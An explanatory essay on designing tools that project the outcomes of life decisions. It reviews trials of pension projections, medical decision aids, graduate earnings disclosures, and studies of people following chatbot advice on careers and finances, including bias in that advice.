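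Users find it harder to notice an option that a tool leaves out than one it adds. Adrian Camilleri, a behavioural scientist at the University of Technology Sydney, described preliminary research to Science News in which a chatbot gave career advice to imaginary people with different incomes. It encouraged the richer ones to dream big and think long-term, and steered the poorer ones towards stability and fewer risks. Some of that may be sensible, because a failed course does more harm to someone without savings. But if a tool drops medical school from a warehouse worker's list, the worker can't see that it made that judgement. Developers can check for this by running the same case with only the income changed. The tool can also list the options it rejected, with a reason for each, so that the user can restore any of them.

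The wording of options affects what people choose, even when the list is fixed. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) found that more people preferred surgery for lung cancer when they read about the chance of living than when they read equivalent figures about the chance of dying. Doctors were as susceptible as patients. A tool that reports that 70 in 100 students finish a course should therefore also report that 30 do not.

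### When to question the question

Sometimes a user asks about the wrong pair of options, or is about to decide in the wrong way. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes draft rules for when an AI adviser should point this out. The note took a couple of days' work, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative. The author imagined important decisions, wrote down what a good adviser would do, and compared that with the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

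In one example, the head of a leading AI company has a safety team that keeps finding odd behaviour in a new model. The team can't tell whether the model is systematically deceptive, and wants to pause development until it has better tools for looking inside the model. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and unwilling to pause. The chatbots mostly responded with detailed strategic analysis. Forethought would rather the adviser first suggested more options, such as publishing the findings, asking the rival chief executives whether the rumours are true, or pausing for ninety days with conditions for resuming. The adviser would also mention that anyone in this position is likely to overrate their own company's safety culture, and ask what evidence would ever be enough for a pause and whether the board and outside auditors should take part.

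A tool that carefully projected only "pause" and "continue" would have done what the chief executive asked but left out most of this. The warehouse worker's case is similar on a smaller scale. If he or she wants to leave because of one bad supervisor, the tool should also list a move to another shift, and it could learn the reason by asking a single question.

Forethought's second example is more contentious. An aide to an American senator has a dozen health bills and needs to recommend two or three that can pass and will be popular at home. Forethought wants the adviser to choose bills by those criteria, then add separately that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously even though it would win few votes, without pretending that it meets the senator's criteria. This is much better than quietly moving the bill up the ranking, but the developer still decides which causes deserve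 a mention, and thousands of aides might receive the same suggestion. Whether such steering is legitimate at all is part of the wider dispute about paternalism.

The draft rules are meant to keep the adviser from becoming a nuisance. The adviser has more reason to step back from a question when the stakes are higher or the user's view seems narrower, but it should answer if the question is clear and it has enough context. The suggested test is whether the user would be grateful for the interruption, now or in hindsight. In another example, an OpenAI executive is about to divide computing power among competing teams, and the adviser suggests a more careful process. When the executive replies that there is no time, the adviser accepts this and gives its view on the allocation.

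All this rests on one person's judgement of a few cases. A developer could test it by having the tool question the framing for a random half of users, recording how often they chose an added option, and asking them months later whether they were glad of it.

### Ranges, icons, scenarios and stories

The tool also has to show how uncertain each projection is, usually by giving a range, and the designer must first decide what that range should cover. With 10,000 people in each group being compared, a tool could correctly give a range of about 2,700 to 3,900 for the average gain of 3,300 a year from starting nursing training. But a worker would probably read this as the range of what they themselves might gain, and that range is far wider.

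In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether people confuse uncertainty about an average with variation in individual results. They used an imaginary contest in which people could pay for better equipment. Those who saw the uncertainty in the average overestimated how much the equipment would help, and offered more for it than those who saw how widely individual results varied. A projection tool should show the range of individual results first, and keep the uncertainty in the average for users who want to know how good the evidence is.

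Experiments suggest that designers can show uncertainty without losing much of their users' trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with more than 5,000 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words such as "could be somewhat higher or lower". Numerical ranges had little effect on trust. Those experiments concerned facts such as the unemployment rate, but *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested forecasts. People decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, and those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a predicted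 temperature. However, they could see the results of their decisions quickly, and people choosing a career cannot.

For a single event, such as qualifying or dropping out, an icon array is often clearer than a range. A 70% chance, for example, appears as a hundred small figures with seventy filled in. *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) found that icon arrays helped people understand medical risks more accurately, whether or not they were good with numbers, but also made the risks seem less serious than numbers alone did.

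Several scenarios can show how pay, hours and health might change together, which neither a range nor an icon array does well. But if a tool shows one good, one middling and one bad future, users may assume that all three are equally likely. It could instead draw scenarios at random from its own predictions, so that likely futures appear more often. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015), people who saw a rapid series of such random draws judged how often one quantity would exceed another more accurately than people who saw standard charts. The warehouse worker's question of how often a nurse would out-earn a team leader has the same form. However, ten written scenarios would take much longer to absorb than ten dots on a chart, and nobody has shown that they work as well.

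A single story is the most vivid format and the most misleading about probability, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year, as reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though its scenario could happen only if the first group's did. The portraits in the MIT experiment included this kind of detail, such as the laboratory coat and the clinic in the background.

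Users can learn from stories why some people come to dislike a job. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions*, found that patients' stories swayed choices between two heart treatments less when an icon array accompanied the success rates. A tool could therefore attach each story to one icon in an array, so that users always see how many other people had a different experience.

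### One decision shown badly and well

Suppose the warehouse worker asks a tool whether to train as a nurse. A badly designed tool offers two buttons, "become a nurse" and "stay in the warehouse". Clicking the first shows the worker's own face at sixty-four, talking about grateful patients, a comfortable home and an extra 6,000 a year. Each detail could come from a real nurse's life, but the 6,000 figure excludes everyone who drops out, and the older face doesn't mention night shifts.

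A better version starts by asking the worker what is wrong with their current job. The worker answers that the work is dull, the pay is poor, and evenings with a small child matter. The tool then compares three options with staying in the job. The figures are invented.

| | Start nursing training now | Work as a care assistant for three months, then decide | Apply for team leader |
|---|---|---|---|
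| How it usually goes | ●●●●●●●○○○ 7 in 10 qualify, 3 in 10 leave | Most people find out whether they like the work | ●●●●○○○○○○ 4 in 10 get the job, 6 in 10 do not |
| Average yearly pay compared with staying | 6,000 more for those who qualify, 3,000 less for those who leave | Slightly less for three months | 3,000 more for those who get it, no change for the rest |
| Evenings and nights | Six nights a month once qualified | Some evening shifts | Most evenings free |
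| Source of the figures | Everyone who started the course, compared with similar people who did not | Local job adverts | The last ten applications at this warehouse |
| Going back | Possible, but the fees are lost | Easy if the employer agrees to leave | Easy |

Below the table, the worker can see the range of individual earnings or read two short accounts, one by someone who qualified and one by someone who left in the second year. The tool marks the team leader odds as weakly supported because they are based on only ten applications. It also lists two options it dropped, a paramedic course that is too far away and a part-time nursing course that is full until next autumn. The worker can wait a year, so they put the nursing course back.

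## What trials of projections without AI found

Researchers have run randomised trials on many of the projections that pension funds, hospitals and governments give people. The best trials tracked what people did with their money, medicines and university applications instead of asking what they intended to do. Most of the projections were a simple page or picture that people received once or twice.

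### Pension projections

Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2012), in *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?*, tested projections on 16,881 employees of the University of Minnesota. Nearly all of them already belonged to a compulsory pension plan. They could also pay into a voluntary one, and about 24% did. The economists randomly assigned whole departments to four groups, three of which received a brochure by internal mail. The last column of the table gives the change in yearly saving compared with the control group, from Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2013), in *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?*

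| Group | What employees received | Extra saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | – |
| Planning | General information, and steps for joining the plan or changing contributions | $36 |
| Balance | The same, plus what extra contributions would add to their account by retirement | $60 |
| Income | The same, plus the yearly retirement income this would provide | $85 |

Only the $85 difference was statistically significant. In the six months after the brochures went out, 5.3% of the income group changed their contributions, compared with 4.1% of the control group. Few people joined the voluntary plan for the first time. Participation across all four groups rose from 24.1% to 24.9%, and the extra money seems to have come mainly from people who were already saving. The control group also increased its saving by $83 a year, so the income group's total increase was about twice as large.

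Among employees who changed their contributions, those in the income group added about $1,150 a year more than those in the control group. This figure is less reliable than the $85 because the brochure affected who made a change, so the two sets of people may have differed in other ways.

The experiment is better evidence for the whole brochure than for the projections in it. The planning group saw no projections and still saved $36 more than the control group. The remaining $49 of the whole brochure's effect could be due to chance.

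### How assumptions change the answer

Someone who saves 100 a month for forty years pays in 48,000. If the money earns a yearly return of r, compounded monthly, the final balance is

100 × ((1 + r/12)⁴⁸⁰ − 1) / (r/12)

This comes to about 93,000 at 3%, 153,000 at 5% and 262,000 at 7%. The highest figure is almost three times the lowest, although the saver gives up the same amount each month. If prices rise by 3% a year, 262,000 in forty years will buy only what about 80,000 buys today. The Minnesota brochures did not adjust for inflation.

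Goda and colleagues also tested whether such assumptions affect what people do. Within the balance and income groups, they randomly varied the assumed return (3%, 5% or 7%), the retirement age (65 or 67) and the example contributions on the chart. The assumed return had no detectable effect on saving. Employees whose brochures used a retirement age of 67 raised their contributions more than those whose brochures used 65, although people who expect to work two more years need to save less. The follow-up survey showed no sign that the brochures had changed when people expected to retire.

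A later retirement age may be more motivating because it makes the projected amounts larger, but that can't fully explain its effect. For a 45-year-old, about the average age in the sample, moving retirement from 65 to 67 increases the projected balance by 20% at most, while raising the assumed return from 3% to 7% increases it by nearly 60%.

The example contributions, included only to illustrate the arithmetic, had a surprisingly large effect. Some employees saw what they would gain by adding $50, $100 or $250 per pay period, and others saw $100, $200 or $500. The bars on the two charts were the same height, and only the printed amounts differed. The second group raised their saving by $104 a year more than the first, which is more than the $85 difference between getting the full brochure and getting nothing.

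A projection tool can avoid some of this by asking users what they can afford to save before it shows any amounts. It should also give results in today's prices and for several rates of return. Designers of pension dashboards, which show people all their pensions in one place, face the same choices. British regulations gave pension schemes until 31 October 2026 to connect to such a system.

### Pension trials in other countries

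Fuentes, Lafortune and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Information as a Tool to Improve Pension Savings*, came closer to testing the projection itself, because their control group in Chile also received advice on saving. The trial used self-service terminals in government offices in and around Santiago, according to IPA's *The Impact of Personalized Pension Projections on Savings Behavior in Chile*. About 2,500 workers on low and middle incomes took part, and all of them learned about ways to get a larger pension, such as making voluntary contributions and retiring later. Workers in the treatment group also saw their own expected pension and how much each step would raise it. One screen that Fuentes and colleagues designed, for example, showed what the pension would be if the worker retired at 66 instead of 65.

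A year later, workers who had seen their own figures were more likely to have made voluntary contributions, and had contributed more, without reducing their other saving. Fuentes and colleagues found that people who had overestimated their pension saved more, which suggests that the projection worked by correcting a mistake. Chile's pension funds had been posting personal projections to members since 2005, according to *Better-informed Workers and Retirement Savings Decisions*, so some workers in the trial may have received one before and not read it or forgotten it.

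Teaching people the arithmetic can also work. Song reported in *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions* (2020) that explaining compound interest to farmers in rural China raised their pension contributions by roughly 40%. The effect was larger among farmers who had underestimated how fast savings grow.

The German and American governments began posting pension statements to millions of people, with different results. *Do Retirement Savings Increase in Response to Information About Retirement and Expected Pensions?* (Dolls, Doerrenberg and colleagues, 2018) compared Germans just old enough to receive an annual letter with others slightly too young, and found that the letters increased private saving. *The Role of Information for Retirement Behavior* (Mastrobuoni, 2011) found that yearly statements taught American workers more about their benefits but did not change when they retired,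 so a gain in knowledge is not proof of a change in behaviour. Those workers may already have been choosing well, or they may have needed more than a statement.

### Choices about treatment

Doctors have tested projections more often than anyone else, using decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options in a health decision, their likely benefits and harms, and questions about what matters to the patient. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, such as joint replacement and prostate cancer screening, and compared the aids with usual care, which could be general information or nothing.

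| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Choice that matched the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Patient left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| Regret | No clear difference (1.2 points lower out of 100) | 22 |

Decision aids have a large effect on risk perception. If 30 in 100 patients have an accurate idea of the risks after usual care, about 58 in 100 would have one after using a decision aid. Consultations lasted about a minute and a half longer when patients used an aid during them.

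The match between patients' values and their choices is closer to what a projection tool is for. An example is whether a patient who cares most about avoiding surgery ends up avoiding it. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to that result, and Stacey and colleagues rate the evidence as moderately certain. Many of these measures count a choice as a match only if the patient also knows enough about the options, so some of the improvement may come from better knowledge and not from different choices.

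Decision aids do change some choices, but not always away from treatment. The 2017 edition of the same review found that about 14% fewer patients chose major elective surgery, a result on the edge of statistical significance. About 12% fewer men chose a blood test for prostate cancer, while more people with diabetes chose to start a new medicine.

The result for regret is harder to interpret, because regret can depend on whether an operation went wrong and whether the patient ever found out that another treatment would have suited them better, as well as on how well informed they were. Health would be a more useful measure, but no study in the review measured the health outcomes linked to patients' preferences (Jordan 2024, *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*). Evidence on whether patients stuck with the option they chose was also inadequate.

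The trials that checked whether patients took their medicine as prescribed had mixed results. *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes* describes two trials of an aid for people considering cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins. In both trials, patients who used the aid knew more about their own risk. In the first, they were also more likely to report taking the drug as prescribed three months later, but the second found no difference at six months. A similar aid for diabetes drugs improved patients' knowledge but did not change their blood sugar or how reliably they took their medicine.

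### Genetic risks and pictures of arteries

Choosing between treatments is usually a single decision made with a doctor, whereas quitting smoking means resisting cigarettes every day. Most smokers also already know that smoking is dangerous. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 18 trials that gave people estimates of disease risk based on their DNA. In theory, a personal estimate might persuade people more than a general warning, but it might also discourage them by making disease seem inevitable.

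The review found no significant effect in either direction on smoking, diet or exercise. The odds of quitting were 8% lower among smokers who learned their genetic risk, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 35% higher. Most of the evidence was low quality, so a modest effect remains possible. *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) examined earlier reviews of all kinds of personalised risk information and concluded that such information does not produce strong or lasting changes in behaviour on its own.

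A Swedish trial called VIPVIZA had better results with pictures. The researchers scanned the neck arteries of 3,532 people aged 40, 50 or 60 and randomly chose half of them to receive the results. These people got a gauge running from green to red, which showed whether their arteries looked younger or older than their actual age, and a red or green dot for each side of the neck, which showed whether fatty deposits had built up there. A nurse phoned them a few weeks later to answer questions. The other half did not learn their results. Both groups received ordinary advice on heart disease.

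*Personalised ultrasound scan showing atherosclerosis helps reduce cardiovascular risk* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports changes in the Framingham risk score, which estimates the percentage chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years. After a year, the score had fallen by 0.58 in the picture group and risen by 0.35 in the control group. If the score is accurate, that difference amounts to about one fewer case per hundred people over ten years. But the score is calculated from risk factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure, not from a count of heart attacks.

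Each person's doctor also received the picture, with a note that deposits indicate a very high risk. Sjölander, Carlberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prescription of Lipid-Lowering and Antihypertensive Drugs Following Pictorial Information About Subclinical Atherosclerosis*, looked at people who were not yet taking a cholesterol drug. Over the next 15 months, 16.8% of the picture group got a first prescription for one, compared with 5.0% of the control group. Among people with deposits, the figures were about 29% and 6%. First prescriptions for blood pressure drugs were almost the same in both groups.

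People's habits changed much less. *Effect of pictorial-based information about atherosclerosis on adherence to lifestyle recommendations* (Wennstig, Själander and colleagues, 2026) scored participants' diet, exercise, smoking and drinking on a scale from 4 to 12. After three years, the average score had risen by 0.25 points in the picture group and 0.09 in the control group. Participants reported their own habits, and only 1,817 of the original 3,532 had complete data.

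The control group received their own pictures after three years. By the sixth year, the difference in risk between the groups was no longer statistically significant, and cholesterol had fallen a good deal in both. Norberg, Wennberg and colleagues believe much of the benefit came from statins (*Evaluation after delayed and repeated intervention in the VIPVIZA-extended randomized controlled trial*, 2026). VIPVIZA is therefore good evidence that a picture can lead to a prescription, but it can't show how much of this was due to patients and how much to their doctors.

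The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that pictures work and genetic risks do not. Hollands, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Visualising health risks with medical imaging for changing recipients' health behaviours*, pooled 21 trials that showed people images of their own bodies. Those who saw the images were 11% more likely to cut down or stop smoking (confidence interval 1% to 23%). That whole range falls within the uncertainty of the genetic results.

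Gene tests and scans, like the aged portraits, don't compare options, so they are not full projections. Parkes, Greenhalgh and colleagues came closer in a British trial of 561 smokers, *Effect on smoking quit rate of telling patients their lung age* (2008). They measured each smoker's lungs and gave half of the smokers the raw measurement. The others were told their "lung age", the age at which an average person would have lungs like theirs, and saw on a graph how quitting would slow the decline. A year later, 13.6% of the lung-age group had quit, compared with 6.4% of the others. Smokers with healthy lungs were as likely to quit as those with damaged ones, so fear of existing damage was probably not the main reason for the difference. The trial was fairly small, but it suggests that a tool should show smokers what they would gain by stopping as well as the harm already done.

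### What graduates earn

Chile's government tested a projection on a decision much like the warehouse worker's. It gave student loan applicants information on what particular degrees cost and what past graduates earned. J-PAL's *Informing Students about Degree Costs and Earnings to Improve Educational Choices* puts the sample at 49,166 students. *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions* (Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2015) found that the information reduced low-income students' demand for degrees with low returns by 4.6%. The information also made these students more likely to stay in college for at least four years.

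Hastings and colleagues report that low-income and low-achieving students who applied for low-earning degrees overestimated past graduates' earnings by more than 100%, while high-achieving students were about right on average. Yet seeing the projections changed the minds of only about 46 of every 1,000 low-income students who would otherwise have wanted a low-return degree. Hastings and colleagues attribute this to strong preferences for things other than money. A student who wants to be a musician may learn that musicians earn less than expected and still choose music, which doesn't mean the projection failed.

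Results elsewhere have also been mixed. *Post-secondary Education and Information on Labor Market Prospects* (Kerr, Pekkarinen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Finland in which students at 97 randomly chosen schools received similar information. A third of the students said it had changed their beliefs, but on average it had no detectable effect on where they enrolled. *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) reports a trial in the Dominican Republic, where boys in their last year of primary school greatly underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. Those who learned the real figures stayed in school 0.20 to 0.35 years longer on average. The poorest boys also revised their beliefs but did not stay in school longer, probably because their families could not afford it.

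### Missing knowledge, present bias and failure to act

Projections should work best when people are held back by ignorance rather than by present bias or a failure to act, and much of the evidence fits this. The Chilean workers who had overestimated their pensions responded more, as did the Chinese farmers who had underestimated compound growth. Smokers, who mostly knew the danger already, hardly responded to being told their genetic risks.

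The follow-up survey in Minnesota was a more direct test. Goda and colleagues asked employees about their habits and compared how strongly different people had responded to the full brochure. In the list below, a "high score" is one standard deviation above the average, a level that about one person in six would exceed.

- A high score for putting off thinking about retirement reduced the response by $233 a year.
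- A high score for living "pretty much for today" reduced it by $208.
- A high score for following through on plans increased it by $320.

Financial literacy made no significant difference. Most respondents in every group already strongly agreed that they understood how saving now would affect their income later. Employees who struggled to pay their bills also responded less, but saving more might have been a mistake for them. Only 22% of employees answered the survey, and university staff are better educated than most people, so ignorance may be a bigger obstacle elsewhere.

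*The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012) compared giving families information about student aid with also helping them apply for it. The trial involved low-income American families who were having their taxes done at H&R Block offices. Some received a personal estimate of the aid they could get, alongside the cost of nearby colleges. Others received the same estimate, and the tax preparer also filled in most of the aid application for them, which took about ten minutes. The estimate alone had no effect. Among high school seniors whose families also had help with the application, 36% completed two years of college over the next three years, compared with 28% in the control group.

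This may also explain why VIPVIZA changed prescriptions more than habits. A patient can get a statin after one appointment and then only has to take a pill each day, but a doctor can't prescribe a better diet in the same way.

Automatic enrolment in a pension plan removes the need to act at all, and the employer need not tell staff what their savings will be worth. Madrian and Shea (*The Power of Suggestion*, 2001) studied a large American company that introduced it. Participation was 86% among employees hired afterwards and 49% among those hired in the year before. In Minnesota, where employees had to sign up for the voluntary plan, participation was still only about 25% after the brochures were sent.

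Automatic enrolment's long-term effect on saving is smaller than these figures suggest. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it raises saving by about 0.6% of income in the long run, after allowing for people who change jobs and withdraw their money. The Minnesota brochure's $85 was about 0.14% of the average salary. The comparison is rough, because the workers and plans were different and the brochure's effect may not have lasted beyond six months, but automatic enrolment probably increased saving several times as much as the projections did.

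But a default is the same for everyone. Many employees in Madrian and Shea's study kept the 3% contribution rate and the low-risk fund that the company had picked, although few earlier employees had chosen either. Someone with high-interest credit card debt might do better to pay that off before saving more. Goda and colleagues point out that information may be better than a default for such people because it lets them decide not to save more.

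A projection tool could combine the two by working out a suitable contribution with the user and then preparing the payroll form for them to sign. Similarly, if the warehouse worker decides to train as a nurse, a half-completed application and a date for finishing it may help them more than another chart of nurses' pay.

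## What happens when people follow AI advice

Unlike the brochures, letters and scans in those trials, AI chatbots can answer questions, and researchers have begun to measure what people do with the answers. Most of these studies test recommendations, which are similar to projections but not the same. There may not yet be a long trial of a full projection tool.

### How often people act on the advice

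*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 British adults each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

The researchers randomly divided these people into eight groups, one for each combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model started with the person's details and answers. A ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby.

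Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose hobby chatbot had also made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Of the three settings, only giving the model the person's details made a reliable difference. With those details, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them.

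All these figures are self-reported. Some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and a yes could mean anything from starting a new job to going to bed early a few times. The control group's 59.5% suggests that people say yes quite easily.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Another AI model had rated the stakes of the main suggestion in each conversation by how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed suggestions with high ratings. The estimate leaned towards people following high-stakes advice less often, but its uncertainty range only just included no difference. Very few conversations reached the top of the scale, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions as large as leaving a job to retrain.

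*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long trial at a large public hospital in China that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits and randomly gave some patients access to an AI chatbot. Each effect on decisions matched the direction of the chatbot's advice. These decisions included the doctors' own, so a chatbot can influence a choice even when the patient then sees an expert.

If people act on AI advice this readily, mistakes in it will do more damage than mistakes in a brochure. Suppose a tool misleads 50,000 of its million users. If 5% of those people act on what it told them, about the share who changed their pension contributions after the full Minnesota brochure, that is 2,500 people. If 60% do, it is 30,000. The comparison is rough, because the Minnesota figure is based on actual changes and the British one on what people said.

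Harmful advice was rare in the British trial. A separate model checked every message before the user saw it, and Luettgau and colleagues estimate that without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen potentially harmful advice. The filter checked messages against good professional practice, so it could not catch advice that was sensible in general but wrong for that person, which is the more likely failure in a projection tool.

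### What the well-being result can show

Following the advice did not make people happier than chatting about a hobby did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, sleep and feelings about work, into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.07 to 0.04.

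If the score has a standard deviation of about one, as such scores usually do, the range rules out all but a tiny average benefit, though a few people could still have benefited a lot. For example, if one person in twenty had gained half a standard deviation and nobody else had gained anything, the average would have risen by 0.025, well inside the range.

Two or three weeks is also too short for many kinds of advice to help. Someone who starts applying for jobs may feel worse for a month before feeling better for years. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but a trial of it would need a much longer follow-up to show whether the advice improved anyone's life.

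The choice of control group also matters. *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 82 people to get a career-coaching chatbot straight away or join a waiting list. Over three weeks, negative feelings fell in the chatbot group compared with the waiting list. Unlike the British control group, who had a friendly conversation with an AI, the people on the waiting list got nothing, so part of a coaching chatbot's effect on mood may come from having any conversation at all.

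In the British trial, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, but the same was true in the control group, where the difference was if anything larger. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions were.

The trial is good evidence that one session of advice from a 2024 chatbot does not lift most people's mood within weeks. It does not show whether the advice led to better decisions. To find that out, researchers would have to define a good decision and then either wait for the results or simulate them.

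### A lifetime of financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues simulated what would happen to people who took a chatbot's advice on spending and investing every year from age 22 until death. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. After checks, 952 people's messages were usable. The simulation then followed 1,000 imaginary people, repeating five steps each year.

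1. It notes the person's age, job status, income and savings. One example is a 26-year-old with a salary of $68,810 and savings of $24,380.
2. It picks a real respondent's messages at random from those written by people of similar age, income and job status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's. The respondent in this example wanted to go out more without using up savings.
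3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer. Here it suggested an emergency fund, automatic investments of 15–25% of pay and a separate account for fun.
4. A smaller model turns the reply into amounts, in this case $44,378 to spend and $17,845 to save.
5. The simulation draws the year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, and the next year begins.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what the respondents said they were doing with their own money, and with the best possible plan according to a standard economic model. In that model, a person chooses how much to spend each year, c₁, c₂ and so on, to make

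E[u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …]

as large as possible. E means the average over everything that might happen, u is how much good a given amount of spending does in a year, and δ is the steady yearly discount from the formula for present bias, which is itself absent here. Because an extra dollar does more good in a lean year than in a rich one, the best plan saves in good years and spends the savings in bad ones.

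The chatbot's advice was sound on the main points. A third of respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people owned shares, almost entirely through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. They also moved gradually out of shares after about 45, as the theory recommends. The chatbot also raised useful subjects that respondents had left out. Only 6% of respondents mentioned keeping money within easy reach, but the chatbot mentioned it in 84% of its replies.

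Most of this improvement depended on people following the advice year after year. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single reply to each respondent's actual finances, the share of people owning stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. No trial has shown that people would keep taking a chatbot's advice for forty years.

### Job loss, drifting investments and too much saving

The chatbot's advice was poor when someone lost their job. In the simulation, job loss cut income by about half, and the chatbot recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. For example, if someone who brings home $60,000, spends $45,000 and has $80,000 in the bank saw their income drop to $30,000, advice of this kind would have them live on about $22,500. Under the economic model, their spending would hardly fall because they would draw on their savings. The model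 already accounts for the risk that their next job will pay less, so that risk is a weak justification for the chatbot's caution.

The warehouse worker would face a similar drop in income while training as a nurse. A tool with the same tendency might project two years of hardship for a worker who had saved enough to avoid it.

The chatbot also let the mix of investments drift as markets moved. Suppose someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and shares rise by 50%. Shares now make up 69% of the total instead of 60%, so the person is taking more risk than they chose. Returning to 60% would mean moving $12,000 from shares into bonds. The chatbot tended to give advice on where to put new savings and to leave existing investments alone, so the proportion in risky investments moved almost one for one with the market. An earlier study of real households found about half as much drift.

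In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals the chatbot recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with a well-known rule of thumb, while almost everyone would withdraw more under the economic model. The model matches the chatbot's advice on saving only with a discount factor (δ) of 1.034, which means counting well-being in twenty years almost twice as much as well-being today. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that this tilt toward the future, the opposite of present bias, may partly make up for people saving less than they are told to, but anyone who followed the advice exactly would spend too little when young and leave money unspent when old.

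The wording of the question explains some of these faults. When the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a structured one that gave all the person's figures, along with assumptions about returns and taxes, spending fell less after a job loss and the implied δ dropped to 0.99. But the investments still drifted. Switching to Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra made little difference to any of these patterns.

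The replies were not very consistent either. When asked the same question five times, GPT-5.2 gave advice on yearly spending that typically varied by about $3,200. A tool could reduce this variation by running each query several times and averaging the results, or by using an ordinary calculator for the arithmetic.

Each simulated year began with a new conversation, and the chatbot could not ask questions. A real adviser that remembered last year's plan might rebalance it. The verdict also depends on the economic model, which omits, for instance, any wish to leave money to children. The criticism about job loss is the most secure, because few goals would justify halving someone's spending while leaving their emergency fund untouched.

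### Who gets the better advice

Choukhmane and colleagues then ran the simulation again with messages from one group of respondents at a time. Incomes, job losses and market returns were identical in every run, so any difference in wealth came from what people had written and how the chatbot replied.

| Messages written by | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial questions wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 lower | Less money in shares |
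| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower | Advice to save less |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower | Less money in shares |

These gaps are about 4–6% of wealth at 60, but they are not pure losses. Shares earn more on average because they are riskier, and a woman who asks about safe savings accounts may want the safety. Someone who saves less also spends more before then. The gaps become a problem when they come from how people phrase a question rather than from what they want.

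Many messages gave the chatbot little information. Descriptions of people's finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* quotes a typical question about where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men "strategy" and "crypto".

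To find out whether the chatbot also treated women differently, the researchers took the messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The chatbot's recommended share of diversified stock funds was 0.96 percentage points lower for messages written by women, regardless of the label. Adding "I am a woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, whether a man or a woman had written the message. About a third of the total difference therefore came from the label alone. This split applies to one year's investment advice, not to the $60,000. Labels for race had no clear effect.

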